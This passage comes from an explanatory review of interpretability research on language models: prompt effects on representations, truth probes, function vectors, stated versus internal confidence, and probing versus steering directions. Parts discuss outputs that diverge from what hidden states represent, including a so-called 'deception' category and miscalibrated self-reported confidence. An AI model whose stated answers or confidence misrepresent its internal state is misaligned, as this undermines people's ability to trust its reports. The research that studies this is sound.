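Across three language models and three models that also process images, the shift accounted for the largest share of the change in new examples. The other steps added less, mostly in middle and late layers, but they mattered for how the examples were arranged. When the new prompt asks about emotion, texts with the same emotion should move closer together, and a constant shift can't do that. The affine map was the first step to come close to the arrangement under the new prompt, and the nonlinear network added less than the affine map had.

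To test the effect on behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model with the old prompt and replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with its converted version. The more flexible formulas generally brought the model's answers closer to those produced by the new prompt than the shift alone did.

This makes it more plausible that a prompt can move a concept without replacing it. An affine map keeps all the information a linear probe could read, provided it doesn't flatten any dimensions. A probe's old direction may stop working even though a new one would read the same concept. However, the experiments covered attributes such as emotion, writing style and number, but not truth.

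They also suggest how a prompt could affect methods that don't use labels. Asking about an attribute tended to separate the examples more clearly by that attribute, which should make it more prominent. In the earlier two-number example, a question that made truth more prominent than opinion would make PCA pick out truth instead of opinion, even though the model represented both with or without the question. This may be why an instruction to interpret questions literally helped the probes that Farquhar and colleagues tested on common misconceptions. Such prompts don't always work. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, most methods still followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

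### Premises that change a probe's verdict

Prompts often contain claims as well as questions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests how such claims affect truth probes. One of its datasets uses school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The prompt contains premises, such as that December falls in New York's winter, each labeled correct or incorrect. A proposed answer follows, and a probe measures whether the model represents that answer as correct.

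The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on hidden states from Llama-2-7B, using prompts without premises. They then added premises to the prompts. When the prompt labeled the premises correct, the probe gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24. When it labeled the same premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41.

The premises are ordinary facts, so calling them incorrect doesn't change which answer is right. A probe that tracked only the model's own view of the world should give the same reading whether the prompt affirms or denies the premises, while one that tracked what follows from the prompt should respond to the difference. This probe fell in between. "True" and "true according to this text" also normally agree, so a false claim in the prompt is a conflict case for them. Schouten and colleagues also compared a base version of OLMo-7B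 with an instruction-tuned one. In later layers, the tuned version was more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise, which suggests that tuning makes a model more likely to treat the prompt's claims as true.

Irrelevant text also changed the probe's readings considerably. Random characters in place of the premises changed them about 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on prompts with premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios measure only the size of each change, so they can't show whether irrelevant text scatters the readings or pushes them all the same way.

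An intervention on Llama-2-13B gives some evidence that the model uses the direction when it evaluates later claims. Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of affirmed premises towards "false" without changing the text. The probe then gave answers supported by the premises a lower probability, by up to about ten percentage points, and gave answers that contradicted the premises a higher one. If the edit had only carried over into later hidden states, both probabilities should have fallen. The opposite movements suggest that the model was combining the premise's apparent truth with its relation to the answer. Some of the effect of context may therefore come from the model applying the same concept to new information.

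### Examples and instructions

Two very different prompts can call for the same task. To get the capital of Egypt, one can write "Map a country to its capital" or give pairs such as Japan and Tokyo, then Chile and Santiago. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model represents the task in the same way in both cases. The comparison shows whether matching answers imply matching representations inside the model, although a task is not a concept like truth.

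They used function vectors, a technique that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To build it from examples, a researcher first collects prompts $P_t$ on which the model performs task $t$ correctly, and averages the output $a_j$ of each head $j$ at the last token:

$$\bar a_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p)$$

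Next, the researcher shuffles the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago and the prompt no longer conveys the task. In this shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the researcher replaces one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{score}_j = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

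The researcher averages these scores over tasks, keeps the 20 heads with the highest averages, and adds up their average outputs for a given task to get the function vector $v_t$. Adding $v_t$ to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model can make the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that didn't describe the task: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They covered about 50 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capitals. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no examples or instructions.

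The models mostly relied on different heads for the two kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. This overlap is still at least ten times what chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in the smaller models, which have 672 heads, and about 0.4 in the larger ones, which have 1,024.

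The cut-off at 20 may also exaggerate the difference. The best heads for examples had average scores two to five times as high as the best heads for instructions, so instructions seem to work through many heads that each contribute a little. A head that ranked twenty-first for instructions would not count as shared, even if it helped almost as much as the twentieth.

The researchers built vectors from the heads they had found with instructions, using those heads' outputs on example prompts, and then did the reverse. The first usually worked better. Heads that matter for instructions therefore carry some useful information about the task when the prompt contains examples, while the best heads for examples are less useful when the prompt contains instructions. This asymmetry is hard to explain if both kinds of prompt simply activate the same mechanism.

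Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of the four main models, as one would expect if each carried information that the other lacked. But adding two vectors also changes the hidden state more, so Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both. The benefit of combining them was clearer when the researchers used the best layer for each model, or tested the vectors on the kind of prompt they hadn't come from. Some of the original gain therefore came from the larger change to the hidden state, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

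Different heads could also write similar information into the hidden state, which later layers read. Among the heads that both kinds of prompt used, outputs were more alike in later layers, so the model's processing of the two may partly converge. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a common task representation that function vectors fail to capture.

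## Asking a model compared with reading its activations

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. Even when the prompt stays the same, different ways of reading the answer can produce several results that could each count as the model's judgement. These results often disagree, either because the methods measure one internal quantity imperfectly or because they measure different quantities.

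### Five ways to read one judgement

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Connecticut. The results might look like this:

| Method | What the researcher records | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | The text the model writes | "Hartford" |
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to that text | 0.62 |
| Repeated sampling | How many of ten randomly sampled answers agree | 8 |
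| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | 95% |
| Probe | The output of a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from hidden states | 0.71 |

Token probability depends on wording as well as truth. "NYC" and "New York City" can both be correct, but they split the probability. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model a proposed answer and recording the probability it assigns to the word "True". Repeated sampling measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

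A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, or it can be well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups $N$ answers into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

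Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Halving every score would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

### One variable with two readouts, or two variables

Suppose a hidden state contains one number $c$ for how likely the answer is to be right, and $c$ is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on four questions. A good probe returns those values, but when asked for its confidence, the model outputs 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Both methods depend on $c$, but they disagree on every question because stated confidence uses a different scale. If the model instead outputs 90%, 90%, 90% and 95%, its answers also no longer show the order of the first three questions.

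Alternatively, the hidden state might contain a second number that represents how confident people usually sound when answering that kind of question. The probe could be reading the first number while the model's stated confidence depends on the second. The two numbers would still be correlated, since people tend to sound surer about easy questions.

A weak correlation fits both accounts. If scores $A$ and $B$ are both linear readings of $c$ with independent noise, then

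$$r_{AB} = r_{Ac}\; r_{Bc}$$

If $A$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $c$ and $B$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $c$, their correlation with each other is only 0.3. Interventions give better evidence, because changing a single shared variable should change both scores, whereas with two variables it should be possible to change one score without changing the other.

### Confident answers and uncertain probes

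An early careful account of these disagreements came from Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to possible answers with those from a linear probe on the final layer. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer high probability, while the probe is uncertain.
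- **"Deception":** the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The term comes from earlier work, and the researchers don't claim that the models intend to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** asking works better on some questions and probing on others.

The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Method | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Science questions (SciQ) | Factual claims (CREAK) |
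|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

When asking the model and probing its activations gave different answers on BoolQ and SciQ, at least one of the two methods was usually uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Suppose the model gives 90% to one answer on each of 100 questions, while the probe gives 55% to the other answer and is right on 55 of them. The probe is right more often than the model, 55 times to 45, but it provides little information about any single answer.

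"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many confident errors. Asking the model was no more accurate than guessing on that dataset, but the researchers used only one prompt template and suspect that a better prompt would substantially change the result. The model may therefore have failed at the task rather than given answers that conflicted with what it represented.

Averaging the two methods' probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, so the model's answers contained information that the probe missed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe reads the model's full judgement and the output is just a corrupted copy of it.

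The probes also had an advantage in the comparison, because they had been trained on labelled questions and the models had not. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that hidden states can contain more information than the output. They read the hidden state at the answer's own words, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut. On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, their probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best token-probability score and 0.74 for P(True).

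They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when the model was usually right. When the model was usually wrong, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Picking the most common answer couldn't produce these gains, so the probe was detecting something that the model's choice of answer didn't reflect.

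The probe seems to have detected something partly specific to the task. When Orgad and colleagues applied probes to other datasets, the probes rarely did better than token probabilities, which fits the earlier evidence that truth directions vary between tasks.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. They define a model's knowledge of a question, relative to a scoring method $S$, as the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores higher than a wrong one $\tilde a$:

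$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activity does clearly better than every score based on its output probabilities. In practice, the experiments compared a probe with three output scores: token probability, length-adjusted token probability, and P(True).

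The probe's score was on average 40% higher in relative terms, with increases ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. On 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

The probe had again received training that the output scores lacked, on about 2,000 questions covering the same four relations as the test (such as who wrote a book or who someone's spouse is), so some of the gap may come from what it learned about those relations. The experiment shows that the activations contained information useful for recognising the answer. However, recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and the model might not be able to use that information when it writes an answer.

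### Better scale or better ranking

Confidence is the best-measured case, because researchers can compare the model's stated probability with a probe's estimate for every answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting answered questions about future events and stated the probability that each answer was right. A probe estimated the same probability from the model's activations. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The two methods were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.758 for the stated probabilities and 0.756 for the probe.

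The probe was therefore no better than the model's stated probabilities at identifying which forecasts were right. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. One variable with a badly scaled readout would produce this pattern, and rescaling the stated probabilities might have closed much of the gap.

In some other models, the probe was also better at ranking than stated probability. For GLM-4.5-Air, its AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for stated probability, and it remained clearly ahead after Sarfati and colleagues excluded responses that had already mentioned a probability during reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead that remained after a similar check could have been due to chance. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe trained only on TriviaQA improved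 both calibration and ranking in two reasoning models. Better calibration is therefore the more consistent finding, but it doesn't account for all of the probe's advantage in every model.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the evidence given to the forecasting model, either removing one news article or adding a misleading one. The probe's score and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of those where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. The two scores evidently respond to much of the same information. However, removing a relevant article could also affect two separate variables, so this doesn't establish that the scores measure the same variable.

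Training can improve a model's stated confidence without changing its hidden states much. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training moved many of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers from high to low stated confidence. Most of the change was in the late step that converts hidden states into a stated score, as one would expect if the model already represented its uncertainty and had learned to report it better.

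### Stated confidence can disagree with itself

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and two that required written answers. On the classification tasks, stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the token probability of the chosen answer.

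They describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. Instruction-tuned models often gave nearly every answer a high score, and their token probabilities were also often close to 1. Scores that barely vary can't show much correlation, even if they come from the same variable.

Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on things that have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

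Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with points deducted for mistakes. They had decided in advance that a stable measure should give correlations of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlations were 0.126 for numbers and labels, 0.247 for labels and passing, and −0.069 for numbers and passing. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

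Noise alone can't easily explain these figures. If all three formats were noisy readings of one variable $c$, the product of the three pairwise correlations would be $(r_{1c}\,r_{2c}\,r_{3c})^2$, which can't be negative. The observed product is slightly negative, so at least one format seems to depend on something else. However, the figures combine several models and tasks, and differences between them could also have produced the negative correlation.

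Because stated confidence was this unstable, its weak correlation with the probe's score (0.086) is weak evidence that the two measure different things. Ghosh and colleagues also trained the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree, not whether an answer was correct. In the network's early layers, the probe usually did no better on factual questions than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

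They also show why a low calibration error can be misleading. A forecaster who gives every answer a 28% chance of being right, when 28% are right overall, has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish good answers from bad. Resolution measures the missing ability:

$$\mathrm{Resolution} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \bar y\right)^2$$

where $\bar y$ is overall accuracy. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, takes both calibration and resolution into account. On 842 questions for which all three scores were available, Ghosh and colleagues found:

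| Score | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration and the worst resolution because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. The forecasting result was the reverse, since stated probabilities ranked answers well but used the wrong scale. Poor calibration and a lack of information are therefore separate problems with stated confidence, and each occurs in some models.

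### Whether both scores come from one representation

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied multiple-choice questions that models could decline to answer. They measured the models' token probabilities, which they rescaled to improve calibration, and the confidence the models stated in a separate run after seeing their own answers. The two measures correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline, even after controlling for the other.

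In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence ($R^2 = 0.39$) and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. Its predictive power for each score was largely independent of the other score. Adding the hidden state as a predictor alongside token probability raised the $R^2$ for stated confidence by 0.27, and adding it alongside stated confidence raised the $R^2$ for token probability by 0.45. Once the hidden state was included, neither score appreciably improved the prediction of the other.

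Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model has one rich representation of confidence, and that each score reflects part of it. The hidden state contains nearly all the information the two scores share, along with some specific to each. Hidden states at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted almost nothing, so the topic alone can't explain the result.

The reported figures are evidence against the two scores being noisy readouts of a single variable. If they were, the correlation between them should be $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.58}$, or about 0.48, but the reported increases in $R^2$ imply a correlation of about 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by 0.48 gives an estimated correlation of roughly 0.74 between the parts of the two scores that the hidden state predicts. This correlation would be 1 if those parts reflected a single variable and 0 if they reflected two unrelated ones.

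This result fits either one rich representation with two readouts or two correlated variables stored in the same hidden state. One variable might measure how strongly the model favours an option, and the other how familiar the options look. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so predicting two scores from it doesn't show that they are parts of one concept. The hidden state was also a weak predictor of which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability.

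Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and found that its stated confidence depends heavily on the hidden state at the line break after the answer. When they replaced that hidden state with one from a low-confidence question, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping hidden states between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%.

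Changing the hidden state just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, although a probe could weakly predict stated confidence from that state. The abstention study predicted both scores from the same position. The model may therefore work out stated confidence later, by evaluating the finished answer with some of the same information. However, the tasks were different, and in the abstention study the model had seen all the options before answering.

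Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report an even clearer separation in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached $R^2$ values of 0.55 and 0.85 respectively, but the cosine between their directions stayed below 0.04.

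That cosine is weak evidence by itself, because the probes used different prompts and plain cosine can miss shared information. Miao and Ungar's erasure test is more convincing. After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its $R^2$. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

One interpretation of the gap between a model's activations and its stated confidence is a readout failure, in which the model represents its chance of success but doesn't use that representation when stating confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets a similar gap in a smaller Gemma model this way. But if the two signals are separate, stated confidence could accurately reflect a different variable.

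Miao and Ungar improved calibration by using the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each stated score. On maths problems, this cut Qwen's ECE from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points. The method would work under either account, because the procedure itself links accuracy to stated confidence.

The relation also depended on the prompt. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions, computed from mean differences instead of trained probes, reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they describe taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for a solution may have been enough to cause the reversal.

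Steering stated confidence under the combined prompt also made the model's solutions less accurate. Either the confidence and accuracy signals aren't fully separate, or the edit damaged the model more generally. To test more directly whether the model uses the accuracy signal to produce its stated confidence, one could change only that signal and check whether stated confidence changes too.

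## Whether the direction that detects a concept also steers it

A probe's direction and a steering vector are both lists with one number for each entry in the hidden state, so researchers often steer with a direction they found using a probe. But Marks and Tegmark found that a logistic-regression direction for truth steered LLaMA-2-13B far less than the mean difference did, although both came from the same statements and labels. The two directions may represent different concepts. A simpler explanation is that detecting a concept and steering it can call for different directions even when there is only one concept.

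### One concept and two directions

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Long sentences raise both. Truth raises only $a$, by 1 on average, so the mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

How well a probe works depends on its separation $d$, which is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements divided by the standard deviation of scores within each class. For a probe with direction $w$, a mean difference of $\Delta\mu$ and a within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

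$$d = \frac{w^\top \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The AUROC formula assumes normally distributed data, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A probe along the mean difference uses only $a$. Its separation is 1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76.

Now subtract $k$ times $b$ from the score. Truth doesn't affect $b$, so the gap between the averages is still 1. But the variance of $a - kb$ is

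$$1 - 1.8k + k^2$$

which is smallest at $k = 0.9$, where it equals 0.19. The separation rises to $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$ and the AUROC to about 0.95. The best probe is therefore (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the mean difference. It gives a large weight to a number that contains no information about truth, because subtracting that number cancels most of the variation due to sentence length.

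The general formula for the best direction is $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Logistic regression finds the same direction when there is plenty of data and both classes are normally distributed with equal covariance.

Steering with (1, −0.9) raises $a$, but it also lowers $b$, as if the sentence had become shorter. The effect on the output depends on how the later layers use $a$ and $b$. For a small push $v$, the output changes by about $g^\top v$, where $g$ lists how strongly the output responds to each of them. If the later layers use only $a$, then $g$ is (1, 0), and the probe direction has 74% of the effect of a mean-difference vector of the same length. If they also subtract $0.9b$ to cancel the noise, then $g$ is proportional to (1, −0.9), and the probe direction is the better steering vector. The example shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best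 direction for steering it, but it doesn't show whether the probe direction or the mean difference will steer a real model better.

The example has only one concept, so the 42-degree angle can't mean that there are two. A much larger angle wouldn't mean that either. If $b$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the best probe would be (1, −9), about 84 degrees from the mean difference, with the same AUROC of 0.95.

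Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix converts it into the change it detects, which allows a fairer comparison with the steering vector. Here, (1, −0.9) becomes (0.19, 0), which points exactly along the mean difference. If the converted probe and the steering vector still pointed in different directions, that would be better evidence of two concepts, although training the probe on limited data could also cause a small difference.

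### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed each direction as

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects heavily for noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-number example, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives (1, −0.45), which is 24 degrees from the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension, because hidden states have very different scales in the three models.

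The two concepts were truth, tested with labelled answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, tested with 2,000 Yelp reviews. For truth, the measure of steering was how much more likely the true answer became relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, "Overall, the experience was" was added to the start of a review, and the measure was the shift from negative to positive words.

Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effects, because a direction could seem to steer well just by disturbing the model more. They measured side effects as the average change in next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

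In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Gemma's mean difference was nearly useless as a probe for truth, with an AUROC of 0.60, but steering with it made the true answer about 75% more likely relative to the strongest false answer.

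They repeated the test at ten layers in each model. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The criterion allowed the two best ranges to overlap, but in 55 combinations they didn't. Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so the 59 results amount to far fewer than 59 independent confirmations.

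The researchers also tried to predict the steering results by assuming that a push affects the output only through its component along the mean difference. The table shows the direction's effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 38% | 21% |
| Truth | Qwen | 33% | 25% |
| Truth | Gemma | 33% | 64% |
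| Sentiment | Llama | 59% | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 63% | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 57% | 100% |

The assumption is roughly right for truth in Llama and Qwen, and it correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. One would expect this if the probe's extra components mostly cancel noise. But the other measured effects are larger than predicted. For the sentiment tests on Llama and Qwen, the researchers conclude that components perpendicular to the mean difference also steer. For Gemma, they attribute the gap to a large part of the mean difference that neither detects nor steers.

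The size of the difference also depends on the text. In the main sentiment test, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. When the probe and the steering test used the same text, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. With matched texts for truth, Gemma's direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered 30% *more* strongly than the mean difference, although a direction slightly closer to the mean difference steered even more strongly. Gemma's mean difference steered much more weakly without an instruction that the original steering prompt included. The best ranges remained separate in all six combinations.

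These experiments show that a good probe can be a poor steering vector, but they aren't evidence of two concepts, because every direction in the family comes from the same labels and the same mean difference. The experiments also can't show that the shared concept is truth. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so a direction for scepticism might both detect the true answers and make them more likely.

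### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions between the models to test whether the directions that detect a concept or the ones that steer it are more similar across models. They ran the same neutral text through each pair of models and fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

Mapping a probe from one model's activations to another's requires a different calculation from mapping a steering vector. Suppose model B stores feature $a$ at ten times the scale of model A and stores feature $b$ at the same scale. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because it needs a smaller weight on the larger number to give the same score. Mapping probes as if they were steering vectors failed badly in every transfer to Gemma, where the transferred probes kept at most 17% of the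 above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes.

When mapped correctly, probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 transfers, the mean difference kept a smaller percentage than the corresponding probe.

The comparison favours probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and by that measure they beat steering in only 9 of the 12 transfers. The maps also fitted the test material less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the transfers were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance. With only three models, this is weak evidence that probes transfer between models better than steering does.

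### A geometry in which the directions agree

There is also a theoretical case that probing and steering find the same concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the model's final step. The model has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary and multiplies it by the last hidden state, $h$, to get the word's probability:

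$$P(y \mid h) \propto \exp\left(h^\top \gamma(y)\right)$$

Consider the concept that separates "king" from "queen" and "actor" from "actress". If the concept is linear, the difference between the two word vectors has the same direction, $\bar\gamma$, in every such pair. That direction also works as a probe, because the log odds of one word against the other are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid h)}{P(\text{king} \mid h)} = h^\top\left(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\right)$$

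Steering requires a different vector, $\bar\lambda$, which makes the female words more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which such independent concepts are perpendicular. They prove that it converts the probe direction into the steering direction. In the version described in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses the covariance $\Sigma_\gamma$ of the word vectors, the conversion is

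$$\bar\lambda \propto \Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\,\bar\gamma$$

Suppose the word vectors have two independent dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, and $\bar\gamma$ is (2, 1). Then $\bar\lambda$ is (0.5, 1), and the two vectors are 37 degrees apart in the original coordinates. Dividing each entry of $\bar\gamma$ by that dimension's standard deviation, and multiplying each entry of $\bar\lambda$ by the same number, turns both vectors into (1, 1).

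This theory doesn't conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results, which concern angles in the original coordinates. In both accounts, one concept can have separate directions for reading and steering, linked by a covariance matrix. But one account uses the covariance of hidden states and the other uses the covariance of word vectors, so their conversions between the two directions need not agree. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations count as the same.

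The theory is most convincing at the last layer and for concepts that pairs of words can express. Sadeghi and Becker steered at middle layers, where many nonlinear steps remain before the output, and no set of word pairs captures whether an arbitrary statement is true.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 and, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that concepts such as gender, English to French and country to capital had linear representations that were perpendicular when the concepts were independent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so right angles between concepts are weak support for the theory. A stronger test would convert a probe into a steering direction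 and check whether it steers better than the original probe and the mean difference.

### Detection and steering across many concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) went beyond truth and sentiment in *AxBench*, comparing methods on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

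The detection test included difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that expressed the concept but ignored the instruction got zero.

The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, did poorly on both tests. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can beat simple baselines at steering.

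The mean difference detects concepts well, which seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that correcting for noise greatly improved detection. One possible reason is that 144 texts give a trained probe little information about which noise to cancel. Another is that AxBench scores every token and keeps the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker score only the last token. When they applied their last-token directions to every token this way, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. The concepts also differ, and a topic such as a bridge may be much easier to detect than whether an answer is true.

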